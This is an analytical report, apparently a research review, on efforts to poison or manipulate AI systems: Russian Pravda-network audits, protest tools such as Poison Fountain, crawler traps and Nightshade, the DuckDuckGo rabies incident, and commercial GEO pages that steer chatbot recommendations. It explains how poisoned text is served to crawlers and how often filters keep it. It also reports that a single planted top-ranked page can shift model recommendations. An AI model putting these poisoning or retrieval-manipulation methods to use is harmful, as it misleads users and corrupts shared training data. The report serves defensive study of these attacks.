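The most widely quoted figure, 33 percent, comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard published in March 2025. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported 5 percent in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The same month, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a broader study of Russian sources in chatbot answers.

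| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5 topics, each put in three ways and five languages |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% | Not measured |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 56 responses (12%) | 34 responses (8%) | Two links in total |

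NewsGuard's findings differed from those of Alyukov's team much less on links to Pravda than on false answers. Differences in their questions explain at least part of the gap in false answers. NewsGuard tested each claim with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. When it asked, for example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no, which makes it easier for a chatbot to reject the claim.

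NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt. If its innocent questions had produced false answers 5 percent of the time, the other two kinds would have needed to average about 48 percent to give the overall result. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study suggests that wording matters, though perhaps less than in that example. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 percent of responses to neutral questions, 18 percent of those to biased questions and 24 percent of those to malicious ones.

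Scoring also accounts for some of the difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In their audit, 20 other answers cited Pravda but described the claim as unverified or subject to conflicting reports. Counting all of these as misinformation would have raised their rate from 5 to about 10 percent.

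The results may also depend on which chatbots were tested. In the later audit, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers, compared with about 2 percent for the other three chatbots combined. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included all four brands, but NewsGuard did not report how each one performed, so the two audits' results for each brand cannot be compared directly.

NewsGuard's report may have improved the later result. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after the report came out, and took five of their questions from it. By then, a chatbot searching for a claim in one of those questions could have found the report and the news coverage of it.

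Both teams chose questions about known false claims, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users see Russian falsehoods. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked about broader subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, and found only two Pravda links. Yet 18 percent of the responses it collected cited a Russian state-attributed source, including RT, its sister outlet Sputnik and sites tied to the intelligence services. On those subjects, other outlets run by the Russian state or covertly linked to it were a much bigger problem than the Pravda network.

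### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web about such a subject may find only propaganda and cite it for lack of a better source, even if nobody set out to manipulate the chatbot.

Their results fit this explanation. Three questions concerned familiar claims that journalists had often debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions cited Pravda. Five questions closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to these cited Pravda. The other 14 citations came from the 160 answers to the five NewsGuard questions.

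The researchers put each question to each chatbot eight times, four times in Manchester and four in Bern, and the answers mostly agreed. The effective sample is therefore closer to the 52 combinations of chatbot and question than to the total number of responses. All 34 citations came from five of those combinations, four of which involved Microsoft's Copilot, so the finding may reflect Copilot's search engine as much as chatbots in general.

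A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create one. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish fighter pilot. Russian state media claimed that a missile strike in Ukraine had killed him. Because he didn't exist, the only material about him was propaganda until someone published a correction.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could deliberately fill data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because they would expect such a campaign to concentrate on obscure subjects and the network translates everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. VIGINUM had already seen this in ordinary web search. In October 2023, the French Pravda site ranked at the top of Google's results for "leader palestine syndicate" but far lower for broad searches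 such as "France Ukraine".

They also argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations in answers to all kinds of questions. This test isn't decisive, because poisoned training data would presumably also have the most effect on obscure subjects, where it has the least competition. The data-void explanation accounts well for where the false answers appear, but it doesn't establish what the operators intended.

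### Training or retrieval

A chatbot's link to a Pravda article is evidence that the chatbot retrieved the article while answering. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump and cited a Pravda article that was at most two weeks old, too recent to have been in its training data. NewsGuard writes mainly about "retrieved data", though it also warns about training.

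Answers without links are harder to trace. NewsGuard counted about 151 false answers, at most 56 of which linked to Pravda. Two of the ten chatbots it tested never cite sources, and others may have found the same claims on the sites that Pravda copies. Some of the false answers could have come from training, but it is impossible to tell which from the audit.

Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, to see what an ordinary user would see, so their audit can't separate the effects of search from those of training data either. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue recorded the chatbots' sources rather than their beliefs, and concluded that the available data were too limited to show whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale.

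DFRLab's completion tests isolated the effect of training, because the base model had no search tool, but the model was too old to have been trained on the Pravda network's articles. A better test would ask a recent model, with search switched off, about false claims that the network spread before the model's training data ended and similar false claims that the network ignored. A higher rate of false answers about the first group would be evidence of an effect from training, though the model could have learned those claims from RT or the other sources that the network copied.

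### Means, motive and opportunity

The network clearly has the means to publish in bulk. Once the software works, copying and translating another article takes almost no effort, and adding a site is nearly as easy. In 2018, TigerWeb registered 30 domains within a few minutes. If the estimates are roughly right, the network's output rose in 2025 despite the sanctions.

The network has a good opportunity at the start of the crime script and an uncertain one later. The operators publish on their own sites, which crawlers can read, so they need nobody's permission. A developer can still discard the articles during curation, most simply by blocking the domains. Copies on other sites would be harder to catch. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Pravda links in Wikipedia articles and in X's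 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. Such links can lead readers and crawlers to the network and may make it look more trustworthy.

Motive is the least certain of the three. A pro-Kremlin client would presumably welcome any influence over AI models, but saturating search results or getting round sanctions would be reason enough to run the sites. Closing the route into training data would not remove those other rewards, so the network would probably keep publishing and its articles would keep turning up in crawls.

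The operators can easily check whether they have influenced retrieval by asking a chatbot about one of their stories and seeing whether it links to their sites. Like any poisoner, they would find it much harder to tell whether they have influenced training. They could run completion tests on models that anyone can download, as DFRLab did, but they would have trouble separating the effect of their copies from that of the originals.

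The network's operators may not need to know why chatbots repeat its claims. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A headline saying that chatbots repeat a network's claims a third of the time serves that purpose, whether the answers came from training, search or someone else's website. Researchers can reduce this reward by reporting how they worded their questions and whether search was on, and by not attributing every false answer to the network.

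## Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data because they object to AI, or to companies using their work to build it. They publish their tools, give their reasons and ask others to join in, so their motives are much easier to establish than the Pravda network's. Junk from several of these projects has reached Common Crawl, and at least one page has reached a released training corpus, but no one has measured the junk's effect on finished language models. The protesters' best-known success, a search engine's report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, came from text retrieved at the time of the search rather than from training data.

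For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities for practical actions against AI. Only 151 of the 3,312 posts that described one concerned data poisoning, not counting altered images. Poisoning text seems to be a minority interest even among people who dislike AI.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers, drew press attention in January 2026. Its operators write on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that such systems threaten the human species. According to Futurism, a source inside the project told the technology news site *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

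A website owner can take part by hiding links to the poisoned material in ordinary pages, or by setting the web server to pass AI crawlers' requests to the service. Neither the service nor the site owner has to carry out the whole crime script, since one supplies the text and the other the page. The developer opened a Reddit community for the project in February 2026 and by June had announced 11 new versions of the generator, each of which took effect without any work by the site owners.

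Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked 322 of them by hand and found that 68 percent contained a false fact, broken logic, or a programming function that was misused or didn't exist. The faulty responses often read well. One sports report names a baseball team that doesn't exist, the Fort Worth Astros, and one piece of code does the opposite of what it should in two cases.

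Common Crawl stored 14 pages of this material between January and June 2026. If all six monthly archives were about the size of April's, those pages made up roughly one in a billion of the total. All 14 came from the developer's site, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent deployment the researchers could identify.

The true uptake could be much higher. Sites can take part without disclosing it, and a search for copies won't find them because the service writes a new response to almost every request. AI companies' own crawlers may also have collected pages that Common Crawl missed. But the Reddit community doesn't look like a mass movement, since the developer wrote more than half of its posts and nearly a quarter of its comments.

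### Whether filters remove it

Reddit users disagree about whether developers' filters would catch this kind of output. In the threads Zhang and colleagues examined, users asserted in 11 that it gets through and expected in 16 that filters would remove it. The researchers ran samples through the three text pipelines they had also tested on ordinary crawled pages. Nepenthes and Iocaine, also in the table, are crawler traps.

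| Material | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM-baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text (web version) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine text | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the pipelines kept Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary pages, largely because only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the text the pipelines removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and they removed none of it for being wrong. Much of Poison Fountain's output imitates technical documentation, and real documentation fails this rule even more often.

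Poisoned code got through filtering more easily. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for programming, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95 percent of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But that pipeline takes code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. Another protest tool already automates such uploads.

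Supporters of these projects often cite the 250-document experiments, but every document in those experiments taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's output contains many kinds of unrelated errors, so it is closer to an attempt at general damage, which would probably require a substantial share of a corpus. Repeated misuse of one obscure programming function might do narrower harm with less text. These are guesses, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output.

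### Crawler traps

A crawler trap, or tarpit, serves a crawler a generated page whose links lead endlessly to more generated pages. Its main purpose is to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth, and any junk that ends up in a corpus is a secondary benefit. Nepenthes and Iocaine both came out in January 2025. Nepenthes sends its pages slowly. It picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones in real prose, so its text makes sense for a few words at a time. Iocaine produces little more than titles, strings of words and links.

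The traps can keep a crawler busy. When Zhang and colleagues crawled an ordinary test site, they ran out of pages after 395 requests. A local copy of Iocaine supplied more than four new addresses per request, and 5,053 were still queued when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests. A crawler that limits how many pages it takes from each site would waste far fewer requests.

Common Crawl stored 495 distinct pages from a maze run by Nepenthes' developer, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The standard filters removed nearly all the Nepenthes and Iocaine text in the tests, but FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1 percent of the blogger's archived pages. When the researchers rebuilt that trap with their own text, its survival rate ranged from 16.4 to 91.9 percent depending only on the punctuation. The filters were reacting to the format of the pages,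 since the text was nonsense in every version.

One page from the Nepenthes maze reached the released FineWeb corpus. Researchers found it by searching more than 443 million documents from two crawls, which had captured 36 of the maze's pages. The page includes a passage about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Its presence proves that maze pages can get into training data, but a single page of this sort is very unlikely to affect a model.

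### Nightshade

Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists poison their own pictures with changes that people barely notice but that teach an image generator to associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Nightshade came up in 465 of the posts that Zhang and colleagues classified as actions against AI, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain.

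In experiments by Nightshade's creators, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023. Later work on similar protective alterations found that they weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images with software before using them. Artists have to choose an alteration before publishing, and developers can look for a countermeasure at any time afterwards.

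AI enthusiasts report similar results. Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts about removing, bypassing or training on altered images in Reddit communities that favour AI or include both supporters and opponents. Of these, 14 described a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed. These are users' own claims, but they give some reason to doubt that results on a 2023 model carry over to current ones. Nightshade also has no effect on a language model trained only on text.

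### The rabies story

The Reddit community r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, publishes nonsense so that AI systems will repeat it. According to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the community began in January 2026, had about 45,000 subscribers by the time of that incident, and describes itself as a source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" One post claimed that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three bean soup.

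The Reddit campaign's best-known false claim is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In a longer version, Vance had bitten Trump, who died of the disease on 7 June 2026. By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was showing users the false claim that Trump had died. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed the error partly to the campaign and partly to the AI combining its sources badly.

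The claim reached users through retrieval. DuckDuckGo says its Search Assist feature looks for relevant web pages, generates an answer from them and links to one or two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer about Trump cited a false article from a site called WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. The article was at most 18 days old, too recent for training data. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The company uses other firms' models, so it could not have corrected the answer by retraining them.

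Some reports of the incident blurred the distinction. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, labels it data poisoning. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, wrote that the model "absorbed" the posts. Yet neither of the two cited sources was a Reddit page. The joke had spread to another website, which presented it as news, and the search feature found it there.

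### The case for poisoning

The protesters have at least two complaints. Poison Fountain's members think AI itself is dangerous. The insider who spoke to *The Register* said "What's left is weapons," arguing that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

Artists and writers more often object to companies taking their work without permission or payment, and to AI systems that imitate their style or replace them. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes a way of disguising writing by swapping letters for lookalike characters. It presents poisoning as a response to unequal control over data, the exploitation of that data and violations of privacy. Its advice is, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them." On this view, people have no duty to supply accurate material to a company that never asked for it.

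The civil disobedience argument links poisoning to earlier forms of protest. An essay republished by the South African technology site Stuff (2026) compares it to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat in Alabama, and to sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Both used disruption to pressure people who had ignored milder complaints.

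Poisoning training data is closer to sabotage than to a boycott. A website owner who blocks crawlers is withholding something, as boycotters do, but a poisoner supplies something harmful, like a saboteur who puts salt in the sugar. Civil disobedience traditionally requires openness, and the protesters are open about their cause, though a site owner who secretly feeds junk to crawlers is less so. It is also unclear what law, if any, most of the protesters are disobeying.

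In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems through poisoning, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. Fooling a search engine about rabies, for example, doesn't give an illustrator more control over her pictures. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) discusses an alternative called algorithmic collective action, in which a group coordinates changes to its data to influence a model. The technique is similar to poisoning, but its purpose is often constructive, such as making the model serve the participants better.

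### Harm to bystanders

Poison also affects people who had no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The rabies story misled people using a search engine, and faulty code in a training corpus could put bugs into the software of programmers who rely on the model. The companies the protesters most want to hurt probably have the most staff and money for cleaning data, so universities and small developers may suffer more.

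Many of the protesters also complain that AI fills the web with falsehoods, which is in tension with their aim of making it produce more. One reply is that people already shouldn't trust AI answers, and that they can learn this from a ridiculous error with little harm. This argument is stronger for a story about a president with rabies than for a plausible mistake in a programming manual.

Someone who only wants to punish crawling can set a trap that wastes a crawler's time without writing false information. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) describes one from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. It feeds crawlers generated pages based on real scientific facts unrelated to the site they are visiting. It has not been proven that these pages avoid spreading misinformation.

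### Opt-outs, robots.txt and payment

AI developers could try to reduce the motive for protest by changing how they collect data, which in Clarke's terms would reduce provocations. Obeying robots.txt would also remove an excuse. A site owner can put poison in a section that the file closes to crawlers, and then argue that any company that collects it has only itself to blame. A crawler that obeys the file never collects that poison.

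Obeying robots.txt helps a developer avoid poisoned data only if poisoners spare the crawlers that obey it, and two of the best-known projects do not appear to. Zhang and colleagues found that the robots.txt file on the Nepenthes developer's site leaves the maze open to crawlers. Poison Fountain's feed returns generated material even when a crawler requests robots.txt. A developer therefore gains nothing by following the rules at these two sites, though other operators may set up their traps differently.

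Robots.txt is also a weak opt-out. Obeying it is voluntary, it doesn't remove copies that a company already has, and only the site's owner controls it, so an illustrator who posts on someone else's platform can't set it. Many site owners have turned to stronger measures, and by July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking is also useful against poisoning, because a site can't poison a crawler it blocks. One of the eight poison and trap sites that Zhang and colleagues traced from Reddit had kept its output out of Common Crawl by blocking the crawler.

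Licensing and payment might satisfy people whose main complaint is that companies use their work for free, but an illustrator who expects a model to replace her may refuse at any price. Working out whom to pay is also difficult. California's A.B. 412 would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, argued in Techdirt in June 2026 that compliance is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works. He also expects the bill to entrench the largest companies. The same lack of records would hinder a licensing scheme that covered individual artists, but not a deal with one large publisher.

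None of these measures addresses Poison Fountain's stated motive. Its members want to damage AI because they think it is dangerous, and even a crawler that followed every site's rules would help build it. For r/poisonai, much of the attraction seems to be the joke. A quick correction by the search engine removes some of that reward, but news coverage restores much of it.

The case for opt-outs and payment as prevention therefore rests on argument and only indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that posting in communities devoted to the dispute over AI rose by 141 percent around March 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator and users shared many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. A developer's actions can stir up discussion, but the researchers did not measure whether poisoning also rose.

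They also found that people who posted about actions against AI were somewhat less likely to post abuse than others in the same community, after adjusting for how much each person posted. This fits better with people looking for a tool that works than with people lashing out. If that interpretation is right, an effective way to refuse crawling might attract some of them, but an apology or a politer crawler probably wouldn't. Researchers could test this directly by following sites that run traps and comparing how many switch them off after gaining reliable blocking or payment with how many do so without either.

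Rules against poisoning look even less promising. Reddit told Gray that it bans AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but on its face that rule doesn't cover jokes that people write themselves. By August 2026, r/poisonai had 46,000 followers, slightly more than before the rabies story. Many of these protesters believe they are doing the right thing, so they aren't relying on an excuse that a rule could remove.

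### Recruiting in public

A protest needs participants, so its organisers advertise. On the social network Mastodon, julianoliver asked people to donate unused domains to a "counter-offensive" against AI crawlers, to serve as entrances to a trap and "Poison-as-a-Service" project. SugarRhi~ (2026) recommended Nightshade and several other tools to artists and writers in an October post, *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, which 132 people reshared within days. Poison Fountain's developer published instructions for common types of web server so that people with little technical skill could take part.

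Defenders can read all of this too. The Mastodon appeal asked volunteers to reply to the post, which could give a developer a list of domains to exclude before the trap had caught anything. Zhang and colleagues found the three sources of junk in their main Common Crawl count by following links and announcements on Reddit. They recommend using such disclosures as a warning sign because this doesn't depend on recognising bad text, which automated methods did poorly. Six language models judged which Poison Fountain responses were defective, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed with one another at 0.92.

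Defenders can't find every source by reading Reddit. The two sites run by Iocaine's developer supplied 88.5 percent of the distinct junk documents the researchers found in Common Crawl, and none of the Reddit posts they collected mentioned either site. A defender would have found both sites by looking up Iocaine's developer. Individual participants are harder to find, because a site owner can follow public instructions without telling anyone. An AI developer can collect samples from Poison Fountain's public feed and train a filter on them, but the project can change its generator for every participating site at once.

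Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that these groups are doing much the same thing as brands that try to influence AI answers. Because the protesters need recruits, defenders have an advantage that they don't have against a marketing firm, which can pay its staff and has good reason to keep its methods secret.

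## Commercial spam, from comment links to text for chatbots

Marketers who fill the web with text usually do it for money, so defenders can try to take away the profit as well as block the text. Search engines tried this in 2005 by making links in blog comments worthless to spammers, but the spam continued. Cutting sellers off from card payments worked better, at least against counterfeit software. Companies now publish text to get chatbots to recommend their products. If a chatbot retrieves the text, they can see results within days, so they have little reason to wait for a future model to train on it.

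### Why links in comments paid

In the early 2000s, search engines treated a link to a page as a vote for it. If many sites linked to a page, the reasoning went, it must have something valuable on it, as InternetNews' *Search Leaders, Bloggers Band to Fight Comment Spam* explains. Google's method, PageRank, also gave more weight to votes from pages that scored well themselves. In simplified form:

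score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of (score ÷ number of links) over all pages that link to it

Here N is the number of pages in the index and d is a constant, usually about 0.85. A link in a comment counted the same as one the blog's owner had chosen, so a spammer who posted on thousands of blogs collected thousands of small votes. This worked even if nobody clicked the links.

According to Wikipedia's *Spam in blogs*, spammers started with online guestbooks and moved to blog comments in 2003. Their software typically posted a phrase such as "nice website" with a link to a shop.

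### The nofollow attribute

On 18 January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* announced that blog software would add the code rel="nofollow" to every link a visitor posted. Readers could still click the link, but the search engine would give it no credit, which removes the blog from the sum in the formula above. The aim was "to make sure that spammers get no benefit from abusing public areas". In Clarke's terms, the measure reduces the reward for spamming.

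Adoption was quick because individual bloggers only had to update their software. WordPress, Blogger, LiveJournal, Flickr and Six Apart, which made the popular blogging program Movable Type, were among the first to sign up. Yahoo promised support within weeks, and MSN planned to follow once it switched to its own search engine, according to The Signpost's *Nofollow tag* (2005).

Nearly three years later, Google's *Simplified Chinese blog* (2007) called nofollow widely accepted but still described spammers "posting overwhelming numbers of links". It advised site owners to approve comments before publishing them, make visitors prove they were human, or turn comments off. In 2019 Google closed comments on one of its own blogs, partly because most were off-topic or spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) concluded that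 nofollow had not prevented comment spam, and its author was still spending about 20 minutes a day on the problem.

These are the impressions of people who dealt with spam, and it is unclear whether anyone ran a controlled test comparing similar blogs with and without the attribute. There might have been even more spam without nofollow. The attribute may also have protected search results, which was Google's main interest, without reducing the spam that bloggers received.

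### Why spam can outlast its reward

Comment spam could continue because posting a comment cost almost nothing. A spammer's average profit per comment is roughly:

profit = (1 − a) × r + k − c

Here a is the share of comments that land on sites with nofollow, r is the value of a link that counts towards ranking, k is the average value of readers' clicks, and c is the cost of posting. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1 cent, k is 0.01 cents and c is 0.001 cents. Without nofollow, the profit per comment is 1.009 cents. If 95 percent of comments land on sites with nofollow, it falls to 0.059 cents. The spammer loses 94 percent of the profit but has no reason to stop, because the average comment still makes money. To earn the same amount as before, the spammer would have to post about 17 times as many comments.

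Some bloggers expected this. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, reported the programmer Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would post anyway in the hope of hitting an undefended site, though Willison himself was optimistic. Posting everywhere is also simpler than writing software that checks each site for the attribute.

In meyerweb's *More Spam To Follow*, Eric Meyer predicted that nofollow would make comment spam worse, because Google had in effect confirmed that such spam worked. One reader replied that spammers could easily find that out for themselves. Another thought that spammers mainly wanted visitors, since many of their sites disappeared too quickly to build any ranking.

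Nofollow changes how a search engine counts a link but leaves the comment's text on the page for a crawler to copy, so it does nothing to keep planted text out of a pretraining corpus.

### Few banks, many domains

Spammers who sold goods also needed a way to take customers' money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed email spam from the message to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, identified sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and bought from them.

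Most of the spammers worked on commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. The businesses that paid them, called affiliate programmes, ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. These steps gave the researchers something close to a crime script, and they looked for the step with the fewest alternatives.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
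|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One registrar had almost 40 percent of the advertised domains | Often less than $1 in bulk, with about 900 registrars to choose from |
| A web server | One company hosted just over 10 percent | As little as $30 a month, with thousands of providers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95 percent of the advertised goods | At least five days, with few willing banks |

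The bank figures come from 76 purchases, which went through 13 banks. To estimate shares of all the spam from these purchases, the researchers assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this, with two small exceptions.

Banks are hard to replace because a shop's bank has to refund cardholders if the shop disappears, so many banks refuse risky businesses. Those that accept them commonly hold back 10 percent of the revenue for three to six months, and a seller who loses the account may lose that money too. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, and many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

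### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and later that year brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers to the card networks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years and attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. A merchant account, which a seller needs to receive card payments, usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchase after an account went out of use.

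| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) | Complaint, software only (16 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% | 38% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks rather than stop selling. For medicines, the share of accounts with no later sale was lower after a complaint, at 13 percent compared with 18 percent, though this is based on only four accounts. Changing banks was still expensive, because the old bank could be holding more than $1 million.

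The effect on counterfeit software was much greater. One large software company complained about every programme and pursued each new account the sellers opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble almost at once. Within weeks, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software). This was nearly true, but two programmes kept their banks by dropping the company's products, which left it with no grounds to object.

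Some medicine sellers also hid the nature of their business from the card networks. In 2010 almost 90 percent of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 up to 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for groceries. Others demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out undercover buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders then went through. Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

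This wasn't a controlled experiment either, since brand owners chose whom to report. A banking crisis in Latvia also hit one of the software sellers' banks that November. But this is still far better evidence than anyone has offered for nofollow, because McCoy and colleagues had records of individual accounts before and after complaints, and the sellers themselves blamed lost payment processing in their messages.

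Losing card payments also hurts a seller in a way that nofollow can't, because a shop that can't take payment loses both the ranking value r and the click value k in the profit formula, however many undefended blogs it finds. Both values depend on somebody eventually buying something.

The method has limited use against today's marketers. The card networks could act because the shops sold counterfeit or illegal goods, but a mattress company that praises itself online has an ordinary bank account and sells a legal product.

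### Text that makes chatbots recommend a product

According to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026), the e-commerce company Shopify has published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms on its blog, always ranking itself first. Marketers call this kind of writing generative engine optimisation, or GEO. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes earlier research in which authoritative language, quotations and statistics affected whether a page appeared in a chatbot's answer. A quality classifier used to curate training data may well favour the same features.

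Chatbots cite such lists. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, found that recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page among 26,283 ChatGPT sources. Peec AI examined 232,000 citations in the software-review field between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that about 11 percent were to lists whose publisher ranked its own product first. The rate was 3.6 percent for ChatGPT and just over 10 percent for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. Both analyses come from companies that serve marketers, and a citation doesn't mean the chatbot recommended the product.

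In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested the effect on recommendations directly. They saved real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand with an invented one in some of the retrieved pages. They gave the results to 12 language models and counted how often each recommended the invented brand. Because they changed only the brand, the difference in the answers must have come from the planted text.

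With the top three results altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13.3 to 73.8 percent of cases. A single altered page in first place led to the recommendation in up to 27 percent of cases, but the same page lower down had almost no effect. A seller would therefore need to get a page to the top of the search results, which the experiment did not test. This may not be very difficult, since more than half of the top results in the sample were on sites where anyone with an account can publish.

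The models' knowledge from training gave them some protection. On average, the attack worked in 82 percent of cases for restaurants but 23 percent for phones and computers, whose real brands the models knew well. Telling the models to be sceptical did not help, and it made several of them easier to fool.

### A paid network in China

In March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese national television showed how a GEO service had made chatbots recommend an invented product. Luo and Chen write that this took hours, but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *GEOHunter* that it took days.

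Tang and colleagues investigated one such service by paying its vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company and noting which accounts posted them. They then searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the names of the vendor's other clients. They added an account to their list if it posted for several clients, copied titles from other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

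They found 3,755 accounts and studied 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Most of these labels are inferred, because only 11 percent of the articles named an identified client in the title. A human checker agreed with 89 percent of the labels in a small sample. Nearly all the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services, including health products and financial advice. The typical account on Bilibili, the main platform studied, had nine followers. Like the Pravda network, this one publishes a lot and has almost no readers, but its commercial motive is much clearer.

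The researchers next asked nine AI assistants the sort of questions that the articles answered. Accounts in the network published 4.5 percent of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including every page that named the relevant client raises the share to 20 percent, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage.

In a separate set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68 percent of the time. These figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions, and clients that published more articles were no more likely to be named.

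One client was a bicycle maker. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming it. Many of the articles described the bicycle trade as "one king and four queens" and named this company as the king. Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, repeated the ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named a rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

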